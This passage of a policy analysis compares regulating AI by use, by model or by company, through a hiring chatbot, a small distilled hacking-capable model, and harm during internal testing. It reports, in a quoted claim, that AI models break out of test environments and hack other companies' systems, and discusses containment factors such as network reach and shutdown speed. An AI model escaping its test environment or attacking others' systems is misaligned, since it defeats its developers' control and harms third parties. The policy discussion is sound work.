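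Officials in the executive branch are also considering a proposal that would attach rules more fully to companies. All developers of advanced AI would have to follow the rules of a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that enforces rules on its own members. Lawfare describes a version in which companies could appeal the organisation's decisions to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. Such a body could update its rules faster than Congress could, but critics fear that the companies would control it.

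### Three cases

The differences between the triggers are clearest in cases where each works badly for some of them:

| Case | Rules on uses | Rules on models | Rules on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruiter ranks applicants with a chatbot | Apply, though it is disputed who has the duties | May cover the model but do little about unfair hiring | May cover the developer but do little about unfair hiring |
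| A small distilled model is very good at finding security flaws | Probably don't apply, since coding isn't a listed use | Compute thresholds miss it, but a capability test might not | Depend on who made it |
| A model does harm during internal testing | Don't apply, since nobody is offering a product yet | Apply only if the law covers models before release | Apply if the company is large enough |

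The recruiter's case favours rules on uses. The employer knows the job and can check which applicants the chatbot rejects, while a developer's test for weapons knowledge is irrelevant to hiring. In the EU, it is still unclear whether the chatbot's provider would share the employer's duties, because the Commission's paragraph 12 remains a draft. A rule on large companies would not replace a rule on uses well, since an employer could rank applicants just as unfairly with a small company's model. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose replacing rules on uses.

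The distilled student model described earlier, with 30 billion parameters, took about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, well below both the EU and US thresholds. New York's original rule on distillation might not have covered it either. Training would take about 1.9 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of peak speed. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $3.8 million, below the rule's $5 million limit.

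A spending trigger would cover this model if a leading laboratory made it, but not if the start-up did, although attackers could do the same damage with either. Only a test of its hacking ability would treat both versions alike. But someone would have to know that the model existed and was worth testing, and a regulator can't test every small model. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to strengthen defences where attacks arrive is most useful here, because companies can fix their software without knowing which model an attacker will use.

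Rules on uses are hardest to apply to harm during internal testing, because the model has no customers and may not have an intended purpose yet. The July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, was one such case. The AI Act is awkward to apply here because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that are still in research and not yet on the market, yet the Commission dates a model's life from the start of its main training run.

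Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would require government tests before a company deploys a model internally. But a model could do harm during the company's own testing, before government evaluators have examined it. In that case, liability for harm to third parties might matter more than the evaluation.

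The risk in such a test depends heavily on the setting, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, including which networks the test computer can reach, who is watching and how quickly they can shut it down. Because the developer controls this setting, a duty on the company is more suitable than a rule on customers' uses or a threshold for released models. The duty could cover every test the company runs, whatever it calls the model. But a billion-dollar trigger would leave out the start-up with a $60 million budget, which might run the same test with weaker barriers and fewer people watching.
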